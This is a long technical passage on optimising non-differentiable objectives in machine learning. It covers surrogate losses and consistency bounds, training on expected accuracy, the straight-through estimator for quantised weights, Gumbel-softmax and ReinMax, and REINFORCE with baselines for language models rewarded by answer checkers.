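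Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that for every convex surrogate there are data on which some linear classifier is almost perfect but the one that minimises the surrogate misclassifies nearly every point. Their data generalise the eleven-point example. A small fraction ν of the points lies at distance 1 on the wrong side of zero, and the rest lie at a tiny distance M on the correct side. Dividing every x in the eleven-point example by 20 gives the case ν = 1/11 and M = 1/20. Their data also include mirror images of the points with the opposite label, so adding an offset to the model doesn't help.

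Convex losses can guarantee a low error rate if a good classifier gets most examples right by a wide enough margin. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most B, and let ν now be the share of examples on which a good classifier's margin is below 1. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν, and no convex loss can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about two. With B = 9 and ν = 1 per cent, the error rate is at most 10 per cent. For the eleven points, B has to be 20 to give the ten points a margin of 1, so (B + 1)ν is 1.9, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Losses that grow faster than the hinge loss are more sensitive to distant points. Their worst-case error grows with B² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for the exponential loss. Cross-entropy behaves much like the hinge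 loss when B is large.

### Guarantees for limited models

Recent theory considers only the set of models that training can choose from, rather than all functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves H-consistency bounds for sets such as linear models and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. These bounds compare the trained model with the best model in the set, on both the surrogate loss and the error rate.

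The bounds also contain the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that a single model in the set can reach, minus the average loss if each input could have its own model. For the eleven points, the best single w has an average cross-entropy of 0.68. With a large positive w for x = 1 and a large negative w for x = −20, the average would be close to zero. The gap is therefore 0.68, which is large enough for the bound to allow ten errors. Training cannot reduce the gap, because it depends only on the data and the set of models. When the set contains all functions, the gap is zero for the usual losses and the earlier guarantee holds again.

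Zhong also proved that the weaker limit for cross-entropy is typical of smooth surrogates. Near the minimum, the possible excess error shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss, so halving the limit on excess error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The hinge loss avoids the square root but has a kink, which can slow down optimisation. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) offers smooth losses without the square root, with guarantees for a given set of models. But Zhong showed that the usual convex losses have no useful bound for most sets of models used in practice when a classifier must also be right under the worst small perturbation of each input.

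A limited model can also go wrong when some errors are worse than others. If missing a phishing email is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any email with at least a 10 per cent chance of being phishing. The common approach is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then lower the threshold. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example with two features where this fails for a linear model at every threshold. With this weighting of errors, the best rule flags an input when x₁ is above −1.1 times x₂, so its boundary is a slanted line. Cross-entropy produces a model that depends only on x₁, so its boundary is vertical, and changing the threshold moves the line sideways without tilting it.

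A hinge loss that weights the two kinds of error by their costs finds the slanted line. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, losses of this type work whenever the model can represent the best possible decision rule. Cross-entropy with a threshold also requires the model to be able to represent the exact probabilities. The eleven points don't meet even the hinge loss's weaker requirement, since no w classifies them all correctly. On real data sets, Finocchiaro and colleagues found a similar gap between the two approaches mainly for very simple models, and with unlimited data and flexibility the two are equivalent.

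### Training on accuracy itself

Averaging over random outcomes can give a step function a slope, as the first section showed. If the eleven-point model draws its answer at random, choosing 1 with probability p, the expected number of right answers is

10σ(w) + σ(−20w),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the same objective as giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, which is how Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 21*, presents digit recognition to students. It approaches its highest value, 10, as w grows, so its best solution is the right one.

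Gradient ascent from w = 0 doesn't find that solution. The slope there is 2.5 from the ten points and −5 from the distant one, so w decreases and stops near −0.088. Expected accuracy has a local maximum of 5.63 at that point, and the model makes ten errors. There is a local minimum at w = 0.088, and only runs that start to the right of it climb towards 10. The slope at w = 0 is also negative if normally distributed noise is added to the score instead of drawing the answer from p, however large or small the noise. Expected accuracy has the right maximum but is harder to optimise than cross-entropy, which has its minimum in the wrong place.

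*EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) trains classifiers on expected accuracy. It adds normal noise to the score of every class, computes the probability that the correct class still scores highest, and follows the gradient of that probability. With very little noise, the objective is nearly a step function with many local optima, and with too much it reflects little more than how common each class is. Training therefore starts with a standard deviation of 10 and lowers it to 1 for neural networks or 0.01 for linear models. The method also limits the credit for answers that are already right by a wide margin, and it rescales the gradient, whose size otherwise grows exponentially during training.

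The motivating example for EXACT has three points, at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, where only the last has label 1. The model scores each point as x − b. Training with cross-entropy gives b = 0.7, which misclassifies the last point, while training with EXACT gives b = 0.125, which classifies all three correctly. Cross-entropy fails here because the model has no adjustable weight on x. With one, training with cross-entropy could also separate the points by making the scores larger.

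On ten small data tables, linear models trained with EXACT had the best or joint best training accuracy on nine. On new data, standard logistic regression was best or joint best on seven tables and EXACT on six. Some of EXACT's gains were large, as on cylinder-bands, a data set of printing faults, where its test accuracy was 77.2 per cent against 72.8 for cross-entropy. The next table gives EXACT's gain over cross-entropy in test accuracy, in percentage points, for image classifiers trained with three optimisers. SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam adapts the step size for each parameter, and ASAM steers training towards flat regions of the loss.

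| Data set | SGD | Adam | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −0.09 | +0.62 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | +0.79 | −1.10 | +0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.28 |

The gains are mostly below one point, and the choice of optimiser often matters more than the choice of loss. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of classes, and it slowed training of a large network by 0.3 per cent with ten classes and 5.5 per cent with a hundred. Karpukhin and colleagues didn't test it on data sets with a thousand classes, such as ImageNet.

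In *Planning to Learn*, Osband (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers on expected accuracy, without adding noise to the scores. Because the correct label is known, he could compute the gradient exactly for each batch. A standard network, ResNet-50, reached 4.2 per cent expected accuracy this way, compared with 62 per cent when trained with cross-entropy at the same learning rate. Both objectives are smooth, so smoothness can't explain the difference.

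Osband's explanation concerns how each objective weights training examples. If p is the probability of the correct label, the gradient of expected accuracy weights an example by p(1 − p), and the gradient of cross-entropy weights it by 1 − p. An example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.09 under expected accuracy and 0.1 under cross-entropy, while one with p = 0.01 gets about 0.01 and 0.99. Training on expected accuracy therefore concentrates on examples that improve quickly now, even when much training remains.

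He showed the effect with a simple model in which training has a fixed budget for raising the log-odds z of each example, where p = σ(z). An easy example has z = 2 and a hard one has z = −4, so their probabilities sum to 0.90. With a budget of 1, the best choice is to use it all on the easy example. With a budget of 4, the best choice is to use it all on the hard one, which raises the sum to 1.38, whereas following the gradient of expected accuracy divides the budget equally and reaches only 1.10. Cross-entropy has the opposite problem when many examples are out of reach, because it gives them the most weight.

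Osband's "horizon loss" weights an example by σ(z + H)(1 − σ(z)), where H estimates how much learning is left. When H is large this is cross-entropy, and as H falls to zero it becomes expected accuracy. At a constant learning rate, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points over cross-entropy for three networks. With a learning rate that falls during training, as is common, the gain was about 0.6 points. He used the test data to tune the constant that sets H, which probably inflates these gains somewhat. Simply switching from cross-entropy to expected accuracy late in training did about as well on MNIST, and slightly better on ResNet-50 with a falling learning rate, so the exact formula matters less than the change of objective. Such a switch would not fix the eleven-point model, because following the gradient of expected accuracy from w = −0.053 leads to w = −0.088.

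### Scores that don't split into examples

Accuracy is at least an average over examples. Other measures aren't, and they matter when one class is rare. If 10 of 1,000 emails are phishing, a filter that flags nothing is 99 per cent accurate. The F1 score, which is common in such cases, is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP),

where TP counts the phishing emails that the filter catches, FN the ones it misses and FP the false alarms. The filter that flags nothing has an F1 of 0. One that catches eight and raises twelve false alarms is only 98.6 per cent accurate but has an F1 of 0.53.

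Catching one more phishing email would raise this filter's F1 by 0.05. If the filter caught only two, with the same number of false alarms, the gain would be 0.07. The value of one right answer depends on all the other answers, so F1 can't be written as a sum of fixed losses per example. A common solution is to estimate probabilities and then choose the threshold that gives the best F1, but estimating the probabilities well takes a lot of data.

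Bao and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, replaced the counts in F1 and similar ratios with surrogate losses, so that the result never exceeds the true score. The new ratio has a single peak wherever its numerator is positive, though it isn't concave. Their algorithm therefore raises the numerator until it is positive and then increases the ratio. A ratio of sample averages is biased, so they estimate the numerator from one half of the data and the denominator from the other half. On average, this gives the correct gradient up to a positive factor. They also derived conditions under which maximising the surrogate maximises the true score. One loss they use has different slopes on either side of zero, which gives it a kink where a calibrated loss for accuracy can't have one. In their experiments the method helped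 most when the data sets were very small.

### When the mismatch matters in practice

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and then cross-entropy and accuracy agree on those data, as a short proof in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) shows. If a classifier gets an example wrong, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. A loss below log 2 on every example therefore means 100 per cent training accuracy. The error rate is also at most the average cross-entropy divided by log 2, so an average of 0.01 allows at most 1.4 per cent errors. For the eleven points, the total loss of 7.50 allows up to ten errors, which is how many the model makes.

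The mismatch grows when the training data contain examples that the model can't or shouldn't fit. Osband replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on correct labels. On ResNet-50, the horizon loss beat cross-entropy by 3.3 points with 10 per cent of the labels changed and by 7.3 points with 50 per cent. On MNIST, even plain expected accuracy had fewer errors on average than cross-entropy once at least 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, though it does worse on clean labels. Cross-entropy keeps giving a large weight to mislabelled examples, and the network gradually memorises them.

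A doctor weighing the risk of an operation needs an accurate probability, not just the most likely outcome. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so for such uses it is the right objective, and training for accuracy can make it worse. In Osband's experiments on ResNet-50, the horizon loss improved accuracy but raised the cross-entropy on test images from 1.47 to 1.77.

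## Networks with rounded weights: a stand-in slope for a step

The error count in the previous section was a step at the end of the computation, so training could use a smoother loss instead without changing the model. Storing a model's weights in few bits puts a step inside the model for every weight, and changing the final loss doesn't remove these steps.

Developers round weights despite the steps this creates because rounding makes a model much cheaper to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 90 GB at 4, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025). *QUASAR* (2026) reports that running language models is overtaking training them as the main recurring cost, and that low precision also makes them answer faster.

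### Rounding during training

Quantisation replaces each weight w with a nearby value on a coarse grid:

ŵ = α × round(clip(w/α)).

Here α, called the scale, is the spacing of the grid, and clip limits w/α to the range of whole numbers the format can hold, which is −2 to 1 with 2 bits and −8 to 7 with 4 bits. With 4 bits and α = 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and so does every other weight between 0.15 and 0.25.

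The simplest approach is to train at full precision and round afterwards. Yang and Aamodt (2025) write in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* that this produces high-quality models at four bits or more. *QUASAR* describes it as increasingly brittle for models that reason or act as agents, because these models work through long texts in which rounding errors can accumulate. Quantisation-aware training instead includes the rounding in the forward pass, so the loss measures the rounded model and training can adjust the weights to compensate for the rounding.

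Raising w from 0.234 to 0.235 changes neither the rounded weight ŵ nor the loss. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to w is its slope with respect to ŵ times the slope of the rounding step. The rounding step has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps, so backpropagation multiplies a useful slope for ŵ by zero.

The straight-through estimator uses 1 in place of that zero. A training step goes as follows:

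1. Round the full-precision weights w to get ŵ.
2. Run the model with ŵ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to get the slope of the loss with respect to ŵ.
4. Use this slope for w as well, as if rounding were the identity function. Weights outside the clipping range get a slope of zero.
5. Subtract η times the slope from w.

The full-precision copy is necessary because a single update is usually much smaller than the grid spacing. Small updates add up in w until w crosses a rounding boundary and ŵ jumps to the next grid value. After training, the developer discards w and keeps ŵ. The method needs no extra passes through the model, which partly explains why it is still the most popular method for quantisation-aware training.

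*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) traces the stand-in slope to Geoffrey Hinton, who considered it in 2012 for networks with hard thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville formalised it in 2013.

### A weight that never settles

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which is rounded to the nearest whole number, and the loss is (round(w) − 0.4)². The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 0.16, while a rounded weight of 1 has a loss of 0.36. The straight-through slope is 2(round(w) − 0.4), which is −0.8 when w rounds to 0 and 1.2 when it rounds to 1.

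Starting from w = 0.2 with η = 0.1, the weight climbs by 0.08 per step to 0.28, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.52. At 0.52 it rounds to 1, so the next step lowers it by 0.12 to 0.40. It then goes to 0.48, 0.56, 0.44 and back to 0.52, and the cycle repeats forever. The loss keeps switching between 0.16 and 0.36.

The weight rounds to 1 in two steps out of five, so the rounded weight averages exactly 0.4. But the stored weight can only be 0 or 1, and a run that stops at an arbitrary step has a 40 per cent chance of keeping 1, the worse value. A smaller η narrows the band around 0.5 in which w moves, but the proportions stay the same.

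A finer grid reduces the problem. If α is 0.1 and the target is 0.44, the rounded weight alternates between 0.4 and 0.5, and the loss between 0.0016 and 0.0036. This fits Yang and Aamodt's report that, in real networks, the estimator works surprisingly well at high precision but causes oscillations at low precision that slow training.

### The gradient of no objective

The forward pass in this example evaluates (round(w) − 0.4)², which has slope zero. The backward pass instead returns the slope of (v − 0.4)² at v = round(w). At w = 0.3 this slope is −0.8, whereas the slope of the unrounded model's loss is −0.2. The backward pass returns −0.8 for w below 0.5 and 1.2 above it, which are the slopes of a lopsided V with its lowest point at 0.5. Training never evaluates this V-shaped function, but its lowest point explains where the weight ends up.

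With two weights, there may be no such function. For the loss round(a) × round(b), the straight-through slopes are round(b) for a and round(a) for b. Suppose we go once around the rectangle with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, adding up slope times distance. Moves along a contribute nothing, because b rounds to 0 throughout. Raising b by 0.2 at a = 0.6 adds 0.2, and lowering it again at a = 0.4 adds 0. The total is 0.2, but the total around a closed loop is zero for the slopes of any real function. The straight-through vector therefore isn't part of a conservative field either, and the convergence theory for ReLU networks doesn't cover it.

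The straight-through estimator can still point downhill. Suppose the loss is a quadratic function of ŵ whose slope changes at a rate c. Moving ŵ up by one grid step α changes the loss by α × slope + cα²/2, and the estimator leaves out the second term. A step in the direction it gives lowers the loss only if the slope is larger than cα/2 in size, which means that ŵ is more than half a grid step from its best value. In the example, c is 2 and α is 1, so the slope at 0 would have to be larger than 1 in size, but it is only 0.8. The estimated change in the loss is a fall of 0.8, but the loss rises by 0.2.

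Yang and Aamodt give an example in which the error does more harm. Their loss is v³ − v/4 at v = round(w), which is −0.75, 0 and 0.75 for rounded weights of −1, 0 and 1. Lowering w never raises this loss, but the straight-through slope at v = 0 is −0.25, so a weight that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 climbs to 0.5 and oscillates there. Replacing the identity with a smoother S-shaped stand-in doesn't help, because its slope is always positive and multiplying by it can't change the sign of the gradient. Momentum may move the weight out of this oscillation, depending on the learning rate.

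Proofs that the estimator works exist mainly for small networks. For a two-layer network with on-off activations and normally distributed inputs, Penghang Yin and colleagues proved in 2019 that the average straight-through update points downhill if the stand-in slope is well chosen.

Yang and Aamodt show that the stand-in slope of 1 is the true slope of the average rounded weight when random noise is added before rounding. If the noise u is drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of round(w + u) is exactly w. For example, 0.3 + u rounds to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. Yang and Aamodt derive similar results for the stand-in slopes used with one-bit weights, each of which corresponds to a different noise distribution.

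The estimate goes wrong because the average loss generally differs from the loss at the average weight. In the example, the average loss under this noise is 0.16 + 0.2w for w between 0 and 1, so its slope is 0.2, which correctly moves the weight towards 0. The straight-through slope, averaged over the same noise, is 2(w − 0.4), which moves the weight towards 0.4. The two slopes are equal when the loss is a straight line.

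### Models released at four bits

Several developers now round weights while training language models for release. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 store most of their weights in about four bits each, and OpenAI applied this rounding during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Moonshot did the same with four-bit weights for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported its benchmark scores at that precision. Microsoft trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025), a model with two billion parameters, from the start with weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and reported performance comparable to full-precision models of similar size.

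Google reported in April 2025 that about 5,000 steps of quantisation-aware training reduced the rise in Gemma 3's perplexity from four-bit rounding by 54 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word fragment, and is lower for better models. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced similar versions of Gemma 4 for phones and laptops.

NVIDIA (2026) used quantisation-aware distillation to make a version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in NVFP4, the company's four-bit number format. In this variant of quantisation-aware training, the rounded model learns to reproduce the full-precision model's output probabilities.

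Models often lose little quality at four bits. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* cites results in which models at four and eight bits, with proper calibration and quantisation-aware techniques, kept over 99 per cent of their full-precision accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure how rounding errors build up over a long piece of reasoning. Small errors, such as storing 3.2 as 3, can also accumulate across layers and steps during training if the training computation itself runs at low precision, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains.

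### Checking the slope against the loss

One way to catch a wrong stand-in slope is to measure the rounded model's loss on both sides of the current weights. Random directions alone would need far too many measurements in a large model, as the first section showed. Yang and Aamodt's method, called FOGZO, uses the straight-through gradient to choose where to measure. It scales this gradient to length 1, giving ĝ, and computes

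v = √β × s × ĝ + √(1 − β) × u,

where s is 1 or −1 at random, u is random noise and β sets how far to trust the straight-through direction. FOGZO then evaluates the rounded model's loss f at w + εv and w − εv and uses

[f(w + εv) − f(w − εv)]/(2ε) × v

as the gradient. An ε of about 0.29 times the grid spacing matches the noise between −0.5 and 0.5 under which the average rounded weight has a slope of exactly 1. In the one-weight example at w = 0.3, with β close to 1, the two measurements are at about 0.59 and 0.01, with losses of 0.36 and 0.16. The estimated slope is about 0.35, which moves the weight down, whereas the straight-through slope of −0.8 moves it up. Once w is below 0.21, both measurements round to 0 and the weight stops.

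β starts at 1 and falls to just under 1, because the straight-through slope tends to fail late in training. Each step needs two extra forward passes, which adds about two thirds to its computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as Yang and Aamodt assume. On a network with 7,960 parameters, random directions alone could beat the straight-through estimator but needed 796 times as much computation as FOGZO to reach the same loss.

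The table shows results for two-bit weights. The fixed scale is a single α for the whole model, and the learned scale is a separate α for each layer, trained along with the weights.

| Model | Measure | Fixed scale: straight-through | Fixed scale: FOGZO | Learned scale: straight-through | Learned scale: FOGZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (images) | accuracy, higher is better | 62.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
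| ResNet-18 (images) | accuracy, higher is better | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| LLaMA, 9 million parameters (text) | perplexity, lower is better | 110.0 | 105.6 | 104.3 | 99.7 |

Learning the scale helped DeiT-Tiny more than FOGZO did, and with a learned scale, most of FOGZO's gains were within the variation between runs. FOGZO's advantage also shrank in larger models. In a language model with 300 million total parameters and two-bit weights and activations, it lowered perplexity only from 22.90 to 22.72. To offset the extra computation, Yang and Aamodt used FOGZO for only the last 30 per cent of training on a model with 30 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. The model reached a perplexity of 37.93, compared with 38.25 for a straight-through run that lasted as long and used more text. FOGZO also needs 32-bit full-precision weights, because 16 bits can't represent its small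 perturbations accurately.

*Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) presents PolyStep, a method that trains networks without a backward pass. PolyStep divides the parameters into small blocks, often of eight. For each block it tries moves in several evenly spread directions, nine for a block of eight, and measures the loss after each one. It then moves the block along a weighted average of the directions, with weights proportional to e^(−loss/ε), where ε is here a temperature. All blocks move at once. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving mass from sources to targets at the lowest cost, and here the blocks are the sources and the directions are the targets. In Le's main experiments, the transport problem reduces to the weights above.

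The one-weight example has only two directions. At w = 0.4, moving up by 0.25 gives a loss of 0.36, and moving down by 0.25 gives a loss of 0.16. With a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.12 for up and 0.88 for down, so w moves down by 0.76 times the step length.

The moves must be long enough to cross a rounding boundary. With eight-bit weights, 99.5 per cent of Le's paired measurements gave identical losses at a distance of 0.00001, but only 0.04 per cent did at 0.001.

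Le tested PolyStep on a small classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from the output of GPT-2, a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. With eight-bit weights in the classifier, PolyStep reached 67.1 per cent and MeZO, a random-direction method, reached 67.3. With one-bit weights, PolyStep reached 72.7, compared with 71.7 for an evolution strategy and 52.0 for MeZO. Without rounding, PolyStep scored only 51.2, while ordinary backpropagation scored 81.6.

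The drawback is that the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of parameters searched. Each update of this 1,538-parameter classifier took about 2,300 evaluations. When Le trained a network with 4.2 million parameters from scratch, its accuracy stayed near chance. He did not compare PolyStep with straight-through training, so the results show what is possible with only loss values, but not whether PolyStep is a better way to train rounded networks.

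### Choosing among several options

Rounding picks between neighbouring numbers, but some networks choose among options that have no order, such as specialised subnetworks that could each process an input. Such a network gives each option i a score θᵢ, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, πᵢ = e^θᵢ/Σⱼ e^θⱼ, and draws one option at random. The rest of the network receives the draw as a list D, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and computes a loss f(D).

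The average loss has a gradient with respect to the scores, but computing it exactly requires running the rest of the model once for every combination of options, which is K^L runs for L independent choices among K options. Differentiating a single draw with its random numbers held fixed gives zero, as in the coin example of the first section. The straight-through estimator uses D in the forward pass and differentiates as if D were π in the backward pass.

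With two options, 0 and 1, and the earlier loss (x − 0.4)², the straight-through slope leads to the same error as it did with rounding. If p is the probability of drawing 1, the average loss is 0.16 + 0.2p, so training should lower p. But the average straight-through slope is 2(p − 0.4), which is negative when p is below 0.4, so training raises p instead.

Gumbel-softmax, which two groups introduced in 2017, replaces the draw with a smooth function of the scores and some noise:

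y = softmax((θ + G)/τ).

G contains an independent Gumbel random number for each option, generated as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. The option with the largest θᵢ + Gᵢ is an exact draw from π. The temperature τ controls how close y is to that draw. At a high temperature, y spreads over several options, and training improves a smoothed version of the objective. As τ falls towards zero, y approaches a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and its slope becomes either tiny or very large.

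If two options have noisy scores that differ by 0.5, the slope of the first entry of y with respect to its own score is 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.07 at τ = 0.1. If the scores differ by only 0.01, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 2.5 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore increases variance, though it also reduces bias. A common variant uses the exact draw in the forward pass and the slope of y in the backward pass.

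ReinMax, which Liyuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, improves the estimate of how the loss would change if the draw were different. In the two-option example, the true difference, f(1) − f(0), is 0.2. The slope at 0 gives an estimate of −0.8 and the slope at 1 gives 1.2, but their average is 0.2. Averaging the slopes is the trapezoidal rule for approximating an integral, and it is exact whenever f is quadratic. The straight-through estimator is exact only when f is linear, as Gourevitch and colleagues note.

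A single draw gives only one of the two slopes, so ReinMax weights them to make the average over many draws correct. With two options, it multiplies the slope by p/2 if the draw is 0 and by (1 − p)/2 if it is 1, while the straight-through estimator always multiplies by p(1 − p). The table gives the estimated slope for the score of option 1 at p = 0.3, where the true value is 0.042.

| Estimator | If the draw is 0 | If the draw is 1 | Average | Standard deviation |
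|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.168 | 0.252 | −0.042 | 0.19 |
| ReinMax | −0.120 | 0.420 | 0.042 | 0.25 |

ReinMax removes the bias here, but its estimates scatter more. The increase in scatter was larger in a neural network that Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, trained to compress images of handwritten digits into a few discrete choices and reconstruct them. The standard deviation of the estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

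Wang and Bui therefore proposed two modifications based on an earlier technique, Gumbel-Rao, which averages the Gumbel-softmax slope over several samples of noise that all lead to the same draw. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest part of ReinMax with this average, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV uses the average only to cancel part of the noise, so its variance and bias fall between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao. The averaging makes these estimators about three times slower.

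The next table shows the loss on new images, where lower is better.

| Estimator | 4 choices among 8 options | 24 choices among 4 options | 8 choices among 64 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.0 | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax with exact draw | 128.7 | 103.8 | 106.0 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.6 | 102.9 | 113.7 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 102.5 | 103.0 |
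| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 103.3 | 102.8 |

The plain straight-through estimator did much worse in every comparison, so its bias matters more than its low variance. The ReinMax versions differed by about one point or less. ReinMax-Rao, which has the lowest variance, did best when each choice had many options. Wang and Bui also tried unequal weights for the two slopes, but equal weights worked best. A more accurate rule would need either the slope halfway between two options, where the model never operates, or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

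All these methods depend on how the loss behaves between the options, although the true objective doesn't. If x can only be 0 or 1, the functions (x − 0.4)² and 0.16 + 0.2x define the same problem, because they are equal at both values. Their slopes at 0 are −0.8 and 0.2, and only the second function leads the straight-through estimator to the right answer. Gourevitch and colleagues treat the choice of formula as part of the problem. Their method replaces the Gumbel noise with a short chain of denoising steps, like those of an image generator. With one step, it is the straight-through estimator.

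Some objectives are defined only at the available options, for example when a person rates each outcome. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (Sornwanee, 2026) handles this case for yes-or-no choices made by comparing a noisy score with a threshold. The method multiplies the outcome's value by a factor that shrinks to zero as the score approaches the threshold. The product has no jump, so backpropagation through the factor gives an unbiased gradient from a single evaluation, without needing a slope for the outcome itself.

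## Language models rewarded for correct answers: learning from sampled outcomes

Most of the methods in the previous section use the gradient of whatever follows the discrete choice. In many language model tasks, there is no such gradient to use. For example, a model might write out a solution to a maths problem, and a short program then returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training should raise the share of solutions that earn a 1.

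A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them in GPT-4. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

The chain rule fails at two points between the parameters and the reward. Each token is a discrete draw, like the choices in the previous section, and the checker's score is flat across wrong answers. If the right answer is 42, both 41 and 7 score 0.

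The average reward still has a slope, as it did for the coin in the first section. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens, too many to sum over, so training has to estimate the slope from a sample of rollouts.

### Differentiating the probability instead of the reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the solution y, and r(y) the reward for that solution. The average reward is

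J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the score-function estimator takes four lines:

1. ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). The checker gives a particular text the same reward whatever the parameters are, so r(y) is a constant and only π(y) has a slope.
2. ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity, and multiplying by π(y) undoes the division.
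3. ∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y). This puts line 2 into line 1.
4. ∇J = the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over solutions that the model writes. Each solution turns up in the sample with probability π(y), which accounts for the factor π(y) in line 3.

Training differentiates only log π(y), not the reward. Statisticians call the gradient of log π(y) the score. Log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the solution's tokens, each given the text before it, so backpropagation can compute its gradient. The model writes a solution, the checker assigns a reward, and training does the same computation as it would for cross-entropy on that text, multiplied by the reward. A correct solution becomes more likely, while a wrong one has reward 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

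Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, present it as the starting point for the methods that train today's reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, so these are policy-gradient methods. The gradient estimate is unbiased, unlike the straight-through estimator's. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, point out that the reward doesn't have to be continuous. However, the estimate has high variance because it uses only the reward's value, not how the reward changes nearby.

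### One draw, with and without a baseline

The coin from the first section succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The log-probability of success has slope 1 − p, and the log-probability of failure has slope −p. At p = 0.5, these slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. Each sample's estimate is its reward times the slope for its outcome. A success earns a reward of 1, so its estimate is 0.5, and a failure earns 0, so its estimate is 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimates average 0.25, which is the true slope of the expected reward, although no single sample gives that value.

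If we subtract 0.5 from every reward, a success gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and a failure gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the exact gradient. Failures now count as much as successes, because making a failure less likely makes a success more likely.

The number subtracted is the baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Baselines matter more when the rewards are far from zero. If a success earned 11 and a failure 10, the task would be the same, but the estimates would be 5.5 and −5. They would still average 0.25, but their spread would be 21 times as large as before. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample again gives an estimate of 0.25.

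Subtracting a baseline b doesn't bias the estimate. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof. On average, the baseline contributes b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which by line 2 above equals b times the gradient of Σ π(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so that gradient is zero. The proof requires that b not depend on the sampled solution, though it may depend on the question. The usual choice is the average reward on that question, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the model's pass rate. This is close to the best choice in general. For the coin, the baseline that removes all the scatter is 1 − p, which equals the pass rate only when p is one half, but this works only because the coin has a single way to fail.

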